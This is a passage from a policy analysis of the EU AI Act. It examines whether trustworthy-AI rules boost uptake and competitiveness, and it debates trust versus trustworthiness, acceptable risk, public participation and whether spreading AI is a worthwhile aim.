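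This evidence is hard to apply to the AI Act, however, because the Act dropped the voluntary label proposed in the White Paper. Job applicants will rarely see the CE mark on the recruitment software that ranks them, and a check can't reassure them if they don't know it exists.

The Commission expected the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, to build trust. Bauer and colleagues tested this in *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?* (2022). They surveyed the same people in Germany before and after the law began to apply, and in a separate experiment gave some respondents information about it. Neither method showed that the GDPR had increased trust in the organisations that collect data.

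Evidence from one country over a short period cannot settle the question. Trust might grow after years of visible enforcement, or rules might prevent scandals that would have destroyed it. The second effect would be very hard to detect, because surveys cannot measure reactions to scandals that never happened. But the closest precedent gives little reason to expect the AI Act to build trust soon.

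### Legal certainty for firms

Rules could still speed up uptake by clarifying what firms may do. About half of would-be adopters cite legal uncertainty, so this part of the Commission's argument addresses a real obstacle. There is no sign so far that the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has reduced it. The share of these firms citing unclear legal consequences was 52.5% in 2024 and 53.6% in 2025, according to the AI Council at BCCI. It is too early to call the Act a failure on this count, because two years of data are not enough to show a trend and the high-risk requirements had not begun to apply by then.

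The data protection figures are more discouraging. The share of would-be adopters worried about breaching data protection rules rose from 48.8% to 52.7% in a year, even though the GDPR had applied for seven years by 2025. Even with a single EU law, firms have to work out how it applies to each new technology.

Technical standards are supposed to clarify much of what the AI Act requires. Until they are ready, a cautious firm may do more than it must or stay out of the market. Postponing the requirements could not by itself make the law clearer.

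The changing timetable added a second kind of uncertainty. In an article on 22 July 2026, eleven days before the original deadline, the AI Council at BCCI told Bulgarian companies that the EU had adopted a delay but that it was still not in force. The article also explained the companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI, a duty the Digital Omnibus loosened five days later.

Liability is another gap, because the AI Act does not settle who pays when AI causes harm. In 2020, one-third of the firms concerned called liability for damage a major barrier, more than said so of citizens' distrust. Kazakova and colleagues found that it was the external barrier that recurred most often when they looked at individual technologies. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, leaving firms with national rules and a revised product liability directive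 that now covers software.

### What uptake does for productivity

The third claim, that wider uptake makes Europe more competitive, has some statistical support. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) compared AI adoption with labour productivity across European countries from 2021 to 2025. Higher adoption went with higher productivity, especially for image recognition and process automation, even after a fixed-effects regression controlled for lasting differences between countries, such as one always having been richer than another.

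The result is an association, and the cause could run either way, since firms that are doing well have more money to spend on AI. The study's publisher, Eurochambres, represents chambers of commerce, many of which help companies adopt AI. The result still deserves consideration, but independent replication would be useful.

Interviews with individual firms are less encouraging. FORSEE's *Digital SMEs’ perspectives on the economic viability of AI* (2026) draws on conversations with representatives of 20 small and medium-sized digital companies that already used AI, in 12 member states. Several said their work had improved, and teams could take on more projects. None said AI had made the company more profitable, and one said, "I can't see an economic benefit; it's a cost". Subscriptions were usually cheap, but testing, integration, training and checking the output all cost money.

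Twenty interviews cannot show what is typical. The two findings are also compatible, since workers may produce more even if competition passes the gain to customers or the company spends the savings on making AI work. Both studies cover AI uptake in general and do not separate AI by whether it meets high standards, whereas the Commission's argument was about the uptake of trustworthy AI.

### Trustworthiness as a selling point

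The case for trustworthiness as a commercial advantage therefore rests mainly on argument. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, made that case in its 2020 reply to the Commission, *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. It said that trustworthy technology helps the European AI sector compete in the long term, because accidents and misuse could undermine the trust the industry needs. It added that the rules had to be proportionate and flexible to avoid stifling innovation.

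The point about accidents is a sound economic reason to regulate. If one company's diagnostic system injures patients, hospitals may become wary of all suppliers, including those that tested their systems properly. The careless company bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to be careful. Common rules protect careful companies from this harm. But this is an argument for a healthy AI market, whether or not the suppliers are European.

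The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, calls for reliability and trustworthiness to become Europe's "defining strengths" in a race driven by speed and scale, according to its press release *Apply AI Strategy* (2026). This would give Europe an advantage over American suppliers only if customers could recognise the more reliable product and were willing to pay for it, and those suppliers were unable or unwilling to match it.

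This seems most plausible in sales to businesses and public bodies. A hospital is legally responsible for its patients' data, has specialists who can read a supplier's documentation, and may pay more to avoid a breach. Since over half of would-be adopters worry about data protection, a supplier that can credibly remove that worry has a selling point. The advantage is much less likely with consumer chatbots, because many people use them without trusting them.

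### Regulation, capital and the single market

Critics thought the framing distracted Europe from its real weakness. In a *Financial Times* column, Wolfgang Münchau wrote that the White Paper combined fear of a high-tech future with "the complacency inherent in the belief that regulation is the solution". He objected to its use of investment data from 2016, because the investment gap had grown since then. He also cited an estimate by Guntram Wolff, then director of the think tank Bruegel, that the United States and China accounted for 85% of AI patent filings. He argued that an intelligent strategy would start from this fact and not "waffle on about 'ecosystems of trust'".

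Münchau was right about the old data, but his evidence concerns who invents AI, and much of the White Paper was about getting European firms and hospitals to use it. A country can file few AI patents and still benefit greatly from AI, just as most countries benefit from aircraft without building them.

In *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report the Commission had requested, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi attributed much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to its small technology sector. He argued that innovative companies struggled to grow because the single market was fragmented and capital was scarce. Nearly 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad. He also cited regulation, particularly the burden of the GDPR and the AI Act.

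A year later, in a speech in September 2025, he went further, saying that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones. He also called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and wanted the EU to pause the Act's high-risk requirements until it better understood their drawbacks. The Omnibus did pause them, though on other grounds.

Independent evidence suggests that privacy rules can reduce innovation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen and colleagues found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave the market, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been intrusive and users better off without them, but this is unlikely to be true of half of all potential new apps.

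But the case for blaming a lack of capital and a fragmented market is stronger. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* accepts that regulation plays a part, "but not as much as the lobbyists would like", and points to scarce skills, a single market that exists only on paper, and a lack of venture capital. According to OECD figures it cites, US firms received about three-quarters of the world's AI venture capital in 2025, or about $194 billion.

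Timing supports this view. North America was already investing far more than Europe in 2016, before the GDPR applied and five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Differences within the EU also support it. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI but only 5.2% of Romanian ones did, under the same European laws. Across the EU, the figures were 55% for large firms and 17% for small ones. These laws cannot explain the eightfold gap between Denmark and Romania, but they could still lower uptake everywhere, and they probably weigh more on small firms, which have fewer lawyers.

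Both sides of this debate can therefore be partly right, because firms face different barriers. Cutting the rules would not help a Romanian manufacturer find the engineers it lacks, while a recruitment company may need guidance on measuring bias that more venture capital would not provide. The surveys suggest that the White Paper's excellence proposals, which included spending on skills and finance, addressed the more important barriers to uptake.

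### Using AI and producing it

Much of the disagreement about competitiveness comes from treating users and producers of AI as one group. European firms mostly buy AI. In the 2020 survey, 59% of firms with AI had bought ready-made software or systems, and only 20% had developed any entirely in-house. The Next Web reports that firms adopting AI now get it almost entirely from American cloud providers.

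Buyers care less about where a model comes from than about its price and quality, so uptake can rise without helping European AI companies. Rules that delay foreign models could help European developers but hurt the far larger number of firms that use AI.

Adoption figures also leave out the costs of depending on suppliers. Many companies FORSEE studied relied on large technology providers, which exposed them to rising charges and made switching expensive. The study concluded that the benefits of AI were uncertain for the small firms but looked much more secure for their suppliers. Finland shows how far the two aims can diverge. More than half of its firms now use AI, but Silo AI, the Helsinki company that called itself Europe's largest private AI laboratory, has belonged to the American chipmaker AMD since 2024.

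## Trustworthiness, acceptable risk and the aim of uptake

In its economic argument, the White Paper assumes that AI which meets the rules deserves trust, and that wider use of AI is worth promoting. Either assumption could be false even if trust increases uptake and uptake makes Europe more competitive. The policy might then spread AI that treats people badly or that they do not need.

### Trust in a benefits office

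Suppose a benefits office buys software that flags possibly fraudulent claims for a caseworker to investigate. Whether people trust the software is a separate question from whether it is trustworthy. It is trustworthy if its flags are usually right, it works about as well for one group of claimants as for another, and claimants can get mistakes corrected.

| | People trust the software | People do not trust the software |
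|---|---|---|
| **It is trustworthy** | Caseworkers act on the flags and find real fraud. Honest claimants receive their money on time. | Caseworkers ignore good warnings and recheck every claim by hand. Payments arrive late. |
| **It is not trustworthy** | Caseworkers accept false flags. Honest claimants lose money, and some do not appeal because they assume the computer is right. | Caseworkers double-check the flags and claimants appeal. The office wastes time but catches many of the errors, and may drop the software. |

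A campaign that persuades people to trust bad software does harm because it removes the checks that were protecting claimants. Distrust can also get a bad system withdrawn. The Netherlands stopped using algorithms to predict welfare fraud in marginalized neighbourhoods after widespread criticism (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*).

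The White Paper said that European AI should be grounded in fundamental rights partly because of "the need to build trust". The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt objected in *Comments on White Paper on AI (EC)* that the point is to ensure trustworthiness, not to do whatever it takes to gain trust.

The Commission named biased data and flawed design as sources of risk. In its June 2020 opinion on the White Paper, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, added risks from the way people use AI, including their tendency to trust automated decisions "blindly" (EDPS, 2020). It cited a report for the Council of Europe, which suggests that one reason may be that officials fear punishment if they go against the software. A caseworker can blame the computer after following a false flag, but would have to explain a mistaken decision to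 override one.

The AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. That awareness will not help much if an office gives them two minutes to review each claim.

People do not always trust algorithms too much. Laux and colleagues describe one study in which respondents gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human expert's, and another in which Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones. They also found that trust can be easy to manipulate. In a Japanese experiment, people were more inclined to trust care plans prepared with AI when told that a human was still involved. Such an assurance could work even if the human barely influenced the result.

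### Acceptable risk as the legal test

A law needs a workable test of trustworthiness, and Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission chose acceptable risk as that test. They analysed the 2021 proposal, but the adopted Act keeps the features most important to their argument. The proposal banned uses of AI with "unacceptable" risks and allowed high-risk systems only if the risks left after safeguards were "acceptable". A conformity assessment was then meant to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

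For most listed uses, the supplier decides what risk is acceptable. It knows the system best but also wants to sell it. The proposal gave no defined role to the people a system makes decisions about. The final Act lets them complain to an authority and, in some cases, ask for an explanation, but gives them no part in the supplier's assessment.

Citizens may not share the supplier's judgement. Research on other technologies has found that people who trust the regulators also tend to find the risks acceptable, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust in institutions comes first, people must trust the Act and its authorities before the Act can make them trust AI. If acceptance comes first, trust depends on how AI affects people in practice. An expert's approval does not produce trust by itself in either case.

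Laux and colleagues then searched for evidence on AI in public services. They narrowed 541 papers down to 71, of which only nine were empirical studies that closely matched their question. They report that none of the nine had participants from the EU, although one described British research published in 2016, when the United Kingdom was still a member.

The results also depended on the task. People in Japan initially trusted a government chatbot less with questions about parental support than with questions about tax or sorting waste. The 2021 proposal treated neither parental support nor waste collection as high-risk, so a general law can miss differences that matter to citizens. Laux and colleagues conclude that the Act's prospects of creating trust are uncertain, and nine studies can hardly support a stronger conclusion.

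Their objection to a single verdict before sale is stronger. They think suppliers and institutions have to keep demonstrating trustworthiness, through repeated checks and a readiness to answer for mistakes. The Act partly meets this standard by requiring suppliers to monitor their systems in use and repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification".

It can be hard to tell when a modification is substantial. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a certified system that sorts a hospital's emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the supplier retrains the system overnight for about a month and changes how it handles fairness and explains its results. The hospital's engineers also make changes. The supplier insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians want a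 full reassessment and some no longer trust it. Ferrario would compare the system with the commitments in its documentation, such as those on accuracy and fairness. Unless the documentation had provided for the changes, the modified system would count as a new one.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

Some philosophers think that nobody can trust AI, because trust depends on another person's intentions or goodwill, and software has neither. Someone may feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but not when a lift breaks down. On this view, people can rely on a machine but can trust only other people and perhaps institutions.

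Ferrario avoids this problem by borrowing the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust, in which trusting someone means believing that they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. An AI system then deserves trust if it meets the commitments in its documentation. But the supplier makes those commitments, so trusting the system comes close to trusting the supplier.

The objection barely weakens the Commission's economic argument, which works almost as well if people adopt AI they can "rely on". But it shows that the law should make particular people and organisations answerable for what an AI system does.

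In *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, Ho and Caals (2024) defend the Act on similar grounds, although they are open to trusting machines. They reject the charge that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. On their reading, the level of risk determines how much evidence of trustworthiness a supplier must provide. Benefit claimants cannot examine a fraud model, just as airline passengers cannot examine an engine, but they can rely on what Ho and Caals call "proxies of trustworthiness", such as the CE mark and human oversight, because public authorities supervise the system behind them.

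Laux and colleagues agree that citizens need intermediaries, but doubt that the Act makes those intermediaries independent enough. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, the supplier pays the fee and, under the 2021 proposal, could choose the assessor, so a lenient assessor could expect repeat business. Where the supplier assesses itself, the CE mark is mainly the supplier's own claim that it complies, backed by the threat of inspections and fines. Ho and Caals give a good account of how the Act could deserve trust, but their account depends on authorities carrying out checks, and in 2026 some of those authorities were still not ready.

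Ho and Caals accept that the usual proxies may not suit systems that are still being tested. They expect companies and authorities to work out new safeguards together in regulatory sandboxes, and call the result "participatory trust". According to an article on Verfassungsblog (2026), few companies are likely to volunteer. Participants that act in good faith and follow the agreed plan avoid administrative fines, but they remain liable for any harm and get little beyond guidance in return. The Digital Omnibus has moved member states' deadline for the sandboxes.

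Newer criticism challenges the law's treatment of trustworthiness as compliance. Mehmet Unver, a law lecturer, warns of "displaced trust" in an essay in *Technology and (Dis)Trust* (2025), by Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues. Auditors and regulators may approve a system that the public still does not trust, leaving a "trust gap". Unver proposes involving citizens' panels in overseeing AI and campaign groups in writing technical standards.

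*Beyond Digital Pessimism*, a chapter on EU digital law, argues that preventing harm is not enough to build trust, and proposes positive duties such as confidentiality and loyalty. For example, an AI shopping assistant that recommends whatever earns its company the highest commission may pose little risk of the kind the AI Act covers, but customers who found out would have good reason to stop trusting the company.

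Chiara Toscano, writing in the same collection as Unver, argues instead that EU law should be built on "institutionalised distrust". If regulators assume that suppliers may abuse their power and make them show otherwise, the public has a better reason to trust the result. This is more useful advice for lawmakers because it fits the benefits office, where checks protect claimants from bad software, and because regulators can follow it without knowing how to change public attitudes.

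### Who should judge the risks

Suppose the benefits office handles 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. On a strict setting, the software catches 90 frauds but wrongly flags 500 honest claimants. On a lenient setting, it catches 60 and wrongly flags 100. An engineer can measure these error rates, but knowing statistics does not settle whether it is fair to investigate 400 more honest people in order to catch 30 more frauds.

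This is the best argument for giving the public a say. Defenders of expert judgement reply that laypeople and politicians often misjudge the costs and benefits of new technology. Public opinion can also conflict with legal principle. In one study that Laux and colleagues reviewed, respondents minded more when an algorithm failed to predict a crime than when it wrongly predicted one, whereas many criminal justice systems take more care to avoid convicting the innocent than to avoid acquitting the guilty.

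Participation may not raise trust as Unver hopes. The British research from 2016 suggested that public engagement could lower trust if it drew attention to too many hypothetical risks. The reason to involve people is that the decisions affect them, and that reason holds even if they become more sceptical.

The Act is less technocratic than its critics suggest, because elected politicians decided which uses to ban and which to treat as high-risk. It also sets up an advisory forum that includes civil society, and requires public bodies to assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. But none of this ensures that the public has a say in the choice between the strict and lenient settings. It would be better if experts measured the errors and the benefits authority, which answers to elected politicians, chose the setting publicly and defended it.

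### Whether more AI is a good aim

Even trustworthy software may not be worth having. The White Paper opened by predicting that AI would change people's lives by "improving healthcare", among other things. Hildebrandt replied, "We don't know that. It depends." She thought the case for promoting AI depended on whether it did what its makers claimed and whether someone had involved the people affected in a serious investigation of its possible harms.

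The EDPS made a similar complaint about the Commission's claim that AI in healthcare and transport was "mature for large-scale deployment". The Commission cited no evidence, and the EDPS warned of the risk of promoting "a blind uptake of AI". It pointed out that researchers had published 531 studies since 2013 on AI for processing and analysing medical images, but only 10 on AI for managing disease. The number of studies is a crude measure of maturity, but the difference shows why a general judgement about "AI in healthcare" does little to help a hospital decide what to buy.

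Campaigners objected to making uptake an aim. Access Now's *Trust and excellence* argues that the uptake of a technology "is not of value in itself", and that governments should consider AI alongside other options where there is evidence of real benefit and no serious harm. *Can the EU make AI "trustworthy"?* (2020), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the Commission for promoting AI across the public sector without requiring scientific evidence of need, even for potentially harmful uses.

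The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, went further in its *Submission to the European Commission on “White Paper on AI”* (Kak, Richardson and Dobbe, 2020), calling it "misplaced" to treat regulation merely as a means to greater uptake. It wanted regulation to help decide which uses of AI were worth pursuing at all, and urged the Commission to stop measuring industrial progress solely by adoption.

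All three groups thought some uses should not spread at all and called for bans or moratoriums on them. Access Now and EDRi would have forbidden AI from deciding on its own who receives social security. The benefits office could have kept its software under that rule only if caseworkers really made the decisions.

Some harms are also hard to see in any single case. The EDPS gave the example of predictive policing that slowly turns a neighbourhood into a heavily patrolled area. No individual resident may be able to prove discrimination, although the whole neighbourhood is worse off. Hildebrandt warned that many small risks could accumulate for the least advantaged people, even if each seemed too minor to regulate.

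The White Paper had the "twin objective" of promoting AI and addressing its risks. Under its proposed requirements for high-risk AI, a supplier would have had to correct a biased fraud detector or keep it off the market. Access Now's claim that the Commission wanted trustworthy AI only to increase uptake is therefore too strong.

But these limits concern how well a system works and what harm it might do, and none requires the buyer to show that the system is needed. The benefits office could buy accurate, carefully supervised software and still achieve less than it would by hiring two more caseworkers or simplifying its forms.

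This matters more when the buyer is a public body. A company that buys useless software bears most of the cost, and its customers can often go elsewhere. Benefit claimants usually cannot, and they may pay for the software through their taxes. Public bodies should therefore have to show a benefit first, as EDRi and Kak and colleagues wanted. Access Now's demand for a human rights impact assessment of every application in every field seems excessive, since it would cover spam filters. The EDPS suggested a middle course modelled on the GDPR, with some basic duties for all AI and more duties as the risk increases.

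Waiting for proof can also cause harm. If software can find tumours that doctors miss, patients suffer while a hospital delays using it. This is a reason to test promising systems quickly, but not to assume they work.

### Protection as a way to build a market

In *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, the political scientist Regine Paul (2024) offers an explanation for why the Commission tied protection so closely to uptake. From policy documents and interviews with experts, Paul concludes that classifying AI by risk helps the Commission build a competitive European market. By banning some uses and promising tight control of others, the Commission can present the remaining products as cutting-edge AI that the world can trust.

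On this account, the categories match rules to dangers, but they also turn an uncertain technology into products with known conditions of sale and give European AI something like a trademark. This explains why the Commission cared about both bans and competitiveness. The protections may still be genuine, since a safety feature can work well and also help sell a product.

Market-building can limit protection in another way. Michèle Finck, a law professor, called the Act "actually deregulatory" in a keynote speech that Bogucki and colleagues report. She argued that common EU rules prevent member states from controlling AI more broadly themselves. The Act might, for example, stop a country from adopting stricter rules for fraud detection.

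An economic motive also makes protection vulnerable, because a safeguard that lawmakers adopted to promote uptake loses its justification if it slows uptake. Kak and colleagues warned in 2020 that talk of a global AI race makes accountability look like "a barrier to progress". The Digital Omnibus partly supports this warning, since lawmakers delayed because of cost as well as the missing standards.

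The aim of increasing AI uptake probably also helped to get the Act adopted. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and an economic aim fitted the Act's main legal basis, the power to build the single market. Business groups and governments that were wary of regulation also had more reason to accept rules that promised wider uptake. Lawmakers still added bans that the White Paper had not proposed, despite the economic argument.

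Economic arguments are therefore useful for winning support, but protections need a justification that holds even if the economic forecast is disappointing. The bans on sexual images that the Omnibus added have such a justification because they protect people from serious abuse, whether or not they lead any company to adopt AI.
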